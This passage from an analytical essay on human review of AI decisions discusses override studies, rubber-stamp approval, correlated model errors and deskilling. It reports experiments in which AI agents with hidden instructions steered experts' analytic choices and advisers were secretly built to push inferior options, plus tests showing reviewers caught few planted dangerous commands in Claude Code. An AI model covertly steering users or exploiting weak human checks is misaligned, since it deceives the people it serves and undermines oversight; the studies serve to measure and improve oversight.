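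The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that making none is best.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides by bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, for 18% overall.

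Some judges may override the algorithm because they are more lenient than its designers, rather than because they predict better. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group's misconduct rate with the rate expected among the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have the same misconduct rate. In terms of Heiner's condition, this comparison separates a judge's view of the stakes from the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

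The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the outcome at a release rate of 100%.

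At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the two rates may not differ, but there is no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

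The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This figure has a standard error of about six points, so the true share could be close to zero or above a fifth. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger. After allowing for statistical noise, their performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more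 low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

The value of overrides can also vary by product category. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of an algorithm's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8%. Their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales but lowered them on products in decline. A likely explanation is that the algorithm had little data on the newer products, so the merchants had information it lacked. The retailer could have gained by restricting overrides only for older products.

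The evidence from college advising is more favourable to human judgement but less direct. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which specially trained advisers used software that flagged students at risk. Students in the programme earned better grades and graduated more often than those with ordinary advisers, although none of the other ten institutions in the trial had significant gains. After learning that a student's medical condition made long walks difficult, one adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, which no administrative record would have prompted.

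To find out how often advisers used such knowledge, Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar enrolment data and tested whether the advisers' actions still predicted how the students did. Five of the 20 types of action did, and these made up 67% of everything the advisers did. The researchers call these actions *potentially* expert. They define an action as truly expert if it improves the student's results, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm couldn't see, and that fact makes it work better. They prove that data on actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that an action is truly expert.

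The 67% figure probably overestimates what people add. Three of the five types of action were associated with worse results, either because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice did harm. The test also compared students using only their data from enrolment, so an adviser who responded to last term's poor grades could appear to have special knowledge, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades too. The software's risk scores were no longer available, so nobody can tell which actions went against its predictions.

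Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide a clearer example of useful overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the workers who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. An algorithm gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

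This is good evidence that experienced staff can notice when a system has malfunctioned, and a reason not to remove them entirely. But it shows only that *r* was greater than *w*. For overrides to reduce errors, *r* may have to be ten or twenty times *w*, as it would at the insurer.

### Ways to limit overrides

If the insurer's staff perform as in the first row of the table, forbidding overrides would cut errors from 920 to 800. It would also lose 240 corrections, and in some places the law entitles people to a human review. Narrower restrictions can keep some of these corrections while blocking more overrides that introduce errors than overrides that fix them.

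**Listed grounds.** The insurer can allow overrides only for stated reasons, such as a misread figure or a missing document. Past cases can show which reasons belong on the list. In the bail study, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court officers had noted, which predicted a lot. No list can cover every unusual fact that would justify an override, because nobody can think of them all in advance. The insurer therefore also needs a category for other reasons, with a stricter check on overrides that use it.

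A list of permitted grounds also won't stop overrides from being one-sided. The court officers who prepared reports for the bail judges could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. An insurer should watch for the same pattern, especially if staff mostly use overrides to refuse claims the AI would have paid, because it rarely hears about wrongly refused claims.

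**Written reasons.** Requiring a written justification will probably make staff override less often, but they may drop good overrides along with bad ones. Two other studies of bail suggest how. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for decisions that followed the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. The pressure changed how often these judges agreed with the algorithm but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting its mistakes.

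Written reasons are more useful as data. Suppose the insurer audits the 600 overrides in the first row and finds that 60 of them corrected misread figures. Of those 60, 57 were right, compared with 183 of the other 540. By allowing overrides only on the first ground, the insurer would reduce total errors from 920 to 746, the figure in the third row. Stated reasons can also reveal something about skill, since the better and worse bail judges reported different ones, though people may not know or admit their real reasons.

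The right to override can be based on a person's track record. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians who think they can beat a formula need a track record to prove it, because so few can. Credentials are a poor substitute. Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between a judge's performance and years of experience, having a law degree or having been a prosecutor. Earlier work in law enforcement was the only background that predicted performance, and judges who had it tended to do worse.

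Records are noisy, though. If the insurer has 20 handlers, 600 overrides a year come to 30 each. Suppose it audits every override and lets a handler keep the right to override if more than half of theirs were correct. A handler whose overrides are right 60% of the time would have an 82% chance of keeping it. The chance would be 10% for a handler who is right 40% of the time and 23% for one who is right 45% of the time, though both do net harm. Even with hundreds of cases per judge on average, the bail researchers could not reliably rate most judges individually.

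A handler who loses the right to override the AI also stops building a record. The insurer can solve this by letting everyone propose overrides and auditing the proposals, whether or not they take effect. The audit would also help handlers learn. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a doctor finds out whether an algorithm was right only after ordering a test. Even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how good the algorithm is and keep overruling it indefinitely.

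A second reader who reviews the handler's proposed overrides has a much easier job than the handler. Among the 600 proposals in the first row, the AI is wrong 40% of the time instead of 8%, so the ratio that the second reader must exceed falls from 11.5 to 1.5. If the second reader approves 80% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones, 192 corrections and 108 new errors go through, leaving 716 errors in total, compared with 800 if the insurer had forbidden overrides. At $20 each, the 600 readings cost $12,000, or about $143 for each of the 84 errors avoided.

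This works only if the second reader can tell good proposals from bad ones. A second reader who approves 80% of all proposals, good or bad, leaves 896 errors. The same problem arises if the second reader simply accepts the AI's answer or the first handler's explanation. Having second readers study the file before they see either would help, as would choosing them from the handlers with the best records.

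I would combine these restrictions. Any handler could correct a misread figure or another listed mistake without a second reader, but would send every other proposed override to one. The insurer would audit a random sample of both kinds of override. Assuming equal stakes, it would drop a ground from the list if fewer than half of the overrides made on it proved right.

### Changing the AI instead

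An organisation can also reduce bad overrides by changing when the AI gives advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each, with recommendations from different algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed to give advice where people were likely to be unsure. They outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. Because the decisions were hypothetical, the size of the gain may not carry over to real managers.

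Frequent overrides for the same reason may also mean that the AI lacks information it could be given. Packers in Alibaba's warehouses sometimes chose smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for some items folding or compressing. Sun and colleagues (2022), whose work Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, changed the recommendations for orders that packers were likely to override. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

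Grove and Meehl similarly recommend that clinicians who believe they have beaten a formula add the facts they relied on to the formula and see whether it improves. If the insurer's handlers keep overriding the AI's refusals of claims from a clinic they know to be honest, the insurer can give the AI that clinic's record. Handlers would then have less reason to override the AI on those claims, and the AI could also use the record on claims that no handler reads.

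## Testing whether case-by-case review changes decisions

Limits on overrides matter only if handlers read the claims. Suppose handlers review each of the AI's 10,000 answers before the insurer pays or refuses a claim. If they approve every answer, the AI decides every claim, and the insurer spends $200,000 a year on reviews that don't change any decisions.

Rules like this are common. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, points out that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four things clinicians need for their review to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs,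 authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene.

The approval rate gives a first clue about whether claims handlers are judging for themselves. The insurer's AI is right on 92% of claims, and its handlers, working alone, are right on 88%. On yes-or-no decisions, the handlers' own answers must therefore differ from the AI's on at least 4% of claims. If they approve 97% of the AI's answers and override only 3%, seeing those answers must have changed some of their decisions. Because the AI is wrong on 8% of claims, they also can't correct more than three of every eight errors.

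### Why a sensible handler stops checking

On routine claims, where the AI errs 5% of the time, a handler reads 20 files on average to find one mistake. People tend to put in less effort when the AI looks reliable. In the fact-checking experiment, they spent less time on statements for which the AI's confidence was high. A heavy workload can also reduce effort. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 10,000 claims need 2,500 hours. If an insurer budgets only 1,000 hours, reviews will average six minutes regardless of its rule.

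None of this requires laziness or bias. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who decides how much work to hand to an AI and how hard to check the results. The chance that a task ends up correct is:

(1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *f* × *h*

Here *d* is the share of work handed over, *h* and *a* are the accuracies of the human and the AI, and *f* is the chance that checking reveals an error. The three terms cover work the person does, work the AI gets right, and AI errors that the person finds and fixes by redoing the task. The worker weighs this chance against their own effort and reward or penalty, while the institution has different stakes in the same outcome.

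On the insurer's unusual claims, the AI is right 65% of the time and staff are right 88% of the time. Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $200 and the handler $40 in lost bonuses and awkward conversations. Deciding a claim from scratch takes $20 of effort. Checking the AI's answer takes $5 of effort and reveals 80% of its errors, and the handler then decides those claims from scratch. For simplicity, assume the insurer also bears the full cost of the effort.

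| | Errors | Effort per claim | Total cost to the handler | Total cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide from scratch | 12% | $20.00 | $24.80 | $44.00 |
| Check the AI's answer | 10.4% | $10.60 | $14.74 | $31.32 |
| Approve it unchecked | 35% | $0 | $14.00 | $70.00 |

The handler does best by approving everything unchecked, which saves them 74 cents a claim and costs the insurer almost $39.

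Small differences between handlers can produce very different behaviour. With these figures, a handler who could find 93% of the AI's errors would still approve everything and have an error rate of 35%, while one who could find 95% would check every claim and have an error rate of about 6%. The jump is partly because the example treats checking as all or nothing. Huang and colleagues let effort vary smoothly, but their workers still switch abruptly between doing the work themselves and handing it over. A worker's payoff changes linearly with the share handed over, so the best share is either none or all.

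The insurer could get this handler to check by raising the cost of a missed error from $40 to $45, or by cutting the effort of a check from $5 to $4, perhaps by showing the invoice beside the AI's reading of it. But if an upgrade then made the AI right on 75% of unusual claims, each check would be less likely to find an error, and the handler would check only if a missed error cost them more than $51.

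On routine claims, that figure is about $165. Even the insurer would gain only $1.24 from each check, assuming that handlers never reject a right answer. If they rejected 3% of right answers and redid those claims, the gain would disappear. So not checking routine claims may be sensible, but the insurer should then stop paying for the review.

The model is theoretical, but a small experiment is consistent with it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. An employer who counts completed tasks would therefore reward people who are more likely to produce invalid solutions.

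### How an agent's opinion became the analyst's

Many professional decisions cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the trial in full.

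Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much an advice service had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The analysis required four choices, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use, and each had two defensible options.

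For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical choices, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin flip therefore raised the probability of choosing a given option from 14% to 86%, a difference of 72 percentage points. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

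That weaker result is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that someone who accepts the agent's measure and method will often reach the conclusion they lead to. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence.

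Anchoring, in which people adjust a first suggestion but don't replace it, probably explains part of the result. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, on 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

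The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting wasn't the cause. If an insurer asks handlers for written reasons, the handlers may likewise present the AI's reasons as their own.

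The trial shows that the agent influenced analysts' choices, but not that this caused errors, because an analyst who took the agent's option every time still made four defensible choices. The trial also can't distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along with it. The agent may even have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without the agent and 6% with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the coin flips determined which options the agent favored, not who had access to it.

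The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, in a field that was new to the analysts, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Agents also don't normally have instructions to argue for one side, though when the researchers ran Claude Code with no assigned leaning, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

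People can also follow an AI towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Advisers secretly designed to promote an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Because those advisers were designed to mislead, the experiment shows how far people can be misled but not how often ordinary AI advice misleads them.

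### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

The best evidence on ordinary malfunctions comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy after every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

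The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI at first, and later did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the physicians overrode it 58% of the time and followed it the other 42%.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. The change was hard to notice because a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% means only three more errors in ten recordings. A physician who sees a few cases a day can't easily detect that, but a department that audited 50 of the AI's answers at each stage would expect about 5 errors at first and about 20 later.

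Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. Researchers often propose this method, called cognitive forcing, to counter anchoring. It didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, this group scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

Among the physicians who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led these physicians to assume that any disagreement was their own mistake.

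Also, 37.5% of the physicians were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and real systems rarely fall to 0%. In the last block, nobody can separate the effect of the wrong answers from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Still, the result for cognitive forcing fits the trial of clinicians described earlier, in which those who gave their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. An insurer that has second readers study the file before they see the AI's answer shouldn't assume that they will stick to what they found. It may still want them to study the file first for another reason, such as limiting the long-term loss of skill.

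Review worked much better in the quiz tournament, where players rarely missed a correct suggestion or accepted a misleading one. They were experts who wanted to win, and they soon found out when an answer was wrong, which insurance handlers rarely do.

Gor and colleagues found that when an AI suggestion agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams missed a correct suggestion more often, at a rate of 60.7%. When players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at indicating who was right. So a reviewer who forms a view first may resist a bad answer from the AI, but may also become harder to correct when an AI shares the mistake.

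### From approving each action to standing permission

Coding agents are one of the few places where researchers can observe case-by-case review in daily work. Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. The user can approve that one command, which is an instance-level decision, or stop Claude Code from asking about such commands again, which is a policy. Users can set this policy with one click in the middle of other work.

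Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission requests. They were not necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. It is easier to form an opinion about a plan than about one more command in a long series, and people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have found a mistake.

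Many users no longer reviewed each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for commands of this kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

People seem to rely less on case-by-case approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

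That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of supervision. In 32% of a sample of interruptions, people corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people miss.

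### Planting errors

An organisation can find out what reviewers miss by putting known mistakes among the ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, since a screener might otherwise never see a weapon. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that any executive who relies on human oversight should run such a test.

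Anthropic tested this on Claude Code with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of those shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about one in twenty, so adding a human reviewer after a good automated check may achieve very little.

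Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, which is a reason for some caution. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. The catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100%.

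The insurer's catch rate on planted errors likewise estimates *r*, the chance that a handler overrides a wrong answer, but not *w*, the chance that they override a right one. If the handlers caught 13.6% of wrong answers and the AI erred on 8% of claims, they would reduce errors only if they overrode fewer than 1.2% of right answers.

Suppose the insurer plants 100 wrong answers over a year and handlers catch 30. The margin of error is about nine points, which is precise enough to judge the review as a whole. But if there are 20 handlers, each sees only five planted errors, far too few to rank the handlers. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. If they were all misread dates, a high score wouldn't measure whether handlers notice unnecessary treatment. The insurer also has to intercept each planted answer before it reaches a claimant.

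The first round should be unannounced, provided staff have agreed to testing in general. Once handlers know that missed errors count against them, they have a personal stake in checking carefully, just as they would with a bonus. That may be a good reason to keep testing, but later results will then show how handlers work when they know they may be tested. Planting too many errors also distorts the results, because people look harder when they keep finding errors.

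### Agreement, time and blind decisions

Real mistakes can serve the same purpose as planted ones. Suppose an independent audit of 500 reviewed claims finds that the AI was wrong on 40 and right on 460. Two teams of handlers with the same overall agreement rate could have done very different work:

| | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right | Overall agreement | Errors after review |
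|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 38 of 40 | 449 of 460 | 97.4% | 49 |
| Second team | 28 of 40 | 459 of 460 | 97.4% | 29 |

The first team agrees with the AI almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and its reviews raise the number of errors from 40 to 49. The second team's reviews lower it to 29. Unlike a planted-error test, this comparison uses the AI's actual mistakes and counts the right answers that handlers change to wrong ones. But it requires many audited claims because errors are rare. With only 40 errors, the second team's 70% agreement rate on wrong answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

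Review time is the easiest measure to collect, since most software already records it. If a file takes four minutes to read and a handler approves it in 20 seconds, the handler didn't read it and the review failed. A long review is much weaker evidence of a good one, because the handler may have spent the time looking for reasons to agree with the AI, or doing something else. The insurer can learn more from how review time varies, for example whether reviews get shorter through the day or take no longer when the AI's answer is wrong.

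In a blind second decision, another handler assesses a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answer or the first handler's. If staff and the AI make mistakes independently, blind decisions should match the AI's on about 82% of the insurer's claims. If handlers who see the AI's answer match it on 97%, seeing it accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. A sample of 400 claims would cost $8,000 at $20 each and measure the blind match rate to within about four points.

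This test measures how much the AI influences staff decisions. To judge whether that influence is good, the insurer also needs the correct answers for the sampled claims. If the AI is right more often than the staff, moving towards its answers will usually reduce errors.

An easier test is to have handlers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Recording answers first didn't help the physicians, but it showed that their unaided accuracy had held up while their final accuracy fell. The insurer could count how often handlers switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. However, people who know the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their own.

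An organisation can copy the design of the analysts' trial by giving two groups of staff the same practice files with opposite AI recommendations. This design is useful where, as in that trial, no answer is clearly right, so the organisation can't plant errors or count known mistakes. If the groups reach the same decisions, the recommendation had little effect, but if each group follows the recommendation it saw, the AI is in effect making the choice. In that case, the organisation should either accept this openly or have someone decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

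Suppose the insurer's handlers catch only a tenth of planted errors on routine claims, even with enough time. The insurer could make the AI the official default for those claims and move the handlers' hours to unusual claims, where the AI is wrong a third of the time and a check is far more likely to find an error. It would then have to judge performance on routine claims by the AI's own error rate, without assuming that a reviewer will lower it.

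## Counting the harms that no single case shows

At an error rate of 8%, the insurer's AI makes an average of 800 errors a year. The number varies more from year to year if errors occur in clusters, as they do when the AI misreads every date in one hospital's format.

Suppose there are *n* claims, each with a chance *p* of error, and let ρ be the correlation between errors on any two of them. It is 0 if an error on one claim is no evidence about another, and 1 if all claims are right or wrong together. Each claim adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of claims adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Together:

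Variance of total errors = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice from single claims. If one claim is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 8% to only 8.9%. But 10,000 claims make almost 100 million ordered pairs, and the tiny effects add up:

| Claims | Expected errors | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
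|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.6 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 27 | 273 |

### One bad year in ten

A correlation of about 0.01 could arise as follows. In nine years out of ten, the AI errs on 7.1% of claims. In the tenth, a fault that nobody notices raises its error rate to 16.1%. Since nobody knows in advance which kind of year it will be, the AI's chance of being right on any claim is still 92%, against 88% for staff. Following the AI therefore looks right on every claim. The totals under three rules are:

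| Who decides | Errors in a normal year | Errors in a bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every claim | 710 | 1,610 | 800 |
| AI and staff decide half each | 955 | 1,405 | 1,000 |
| Staff decide every claim | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

If each error does the same harm regardless of how many there are, the AI should still decide everything, because correlation between errors doesn't change the average harm. The argument for caution works only if total harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose the insurer's appeals office can correct 1,500 wrong decisions a year, and the regulator would suspend the insurer's licence if there were more.

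At $200 an error and $20 a claim for staff time, having the AI decide every claim saves $280,000 a year compared with staff. A suspension one year in ten would outweigh that saving if each suspension cost more than $2.8 million. Splitting the claims evenly also keeps the total below 1,500 and costs $140,000 a year more than using the AI alone, so it is worth doing if a suspension costs more than $1.4 million. The purpose of the split is to limit the total, so nothing in an individual claim's file explains why that claim should go to staff.

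Even if the insurer audited all 10,000 claims from a normal year, it would find an error rate of 7.1% and learn nothing about the danger in the tenth year. Comparing many periods or hospitals, or testing the AI on deliberately altered forms, would reveal some of the clustering.

Staff errors are correlated too, since handlers share a manual and often the same training. But a handler's personal habits affect only that handler's claims. Suppose 20 handlers decide 500 claims each, and errors have a correlation of 0.01 within each handler's claims but none between handlers. The standard deviation of the total number of errors is then about 80. It would be about 327 if the same correlation held across all 10,000 claims. Replacing 20 people with one system can therefore make bad years worse, even if the system is no more erratic than each handler.

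### Do different models make different mistakes?

The insurer could divide its claims between two AI systems, or have one check the other. How much this helps depends on how often both systems fail on the same claim, which is separate from the correlation between claims in the formula. Researchers have found a large overlap in the failures of different language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may have come from the questions,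 because a plausible wrong option can lead many models to the same answer, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that are right appear to share an error.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An insurer has a similar problem if it uses a second AI to establish the correct answers for an audit. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

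There is less evidence on how people compare. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions. It cites a 2014 paper for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is weak unless both figures come from similar questions and calculations. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each question. Neither figure measures how errors cluster across the cases that one person or one AI decides.

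### Many organisations using the same system

If several organisations rely on one system, a person it misjudges may have nowhere else to go. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five refuse one good applicant in 100,000. If they share a system that gives each applicant the same answer everywhere, all five refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender can see the difference in its own records.

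Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model and it gave them identical rankings, 75% would get none.

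Some of that exclusion is correct, since 20 accurate and independent recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that a shared system can benefit applicants on average, because firms still fill about the same number of jobs and applicants who receive offers have more to choose from. But a suitable applicant whom every firm rejects for the same wrong reason does not share in that benefit.

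### Losing the skill to work without the AI

Handing a category of cases to an AI can also change the people who used to decide them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, but used it only on some dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

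Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

On the days when the AI was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A clinic that compared those days only with the other days in the same months would conclude that the AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But detection across all these days was about 24%, lower than before the AI was introduced. If the AI caused that decline, it helped in the examinations where doctors used it, but the policy of using it lowered detection overall.

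There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also questions whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

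The fall was largest at the clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, which could be regression to the mean. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the association, but the researchers couldn't adjust for the busier schedule in the same way. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the effect on patients' health is unclear.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

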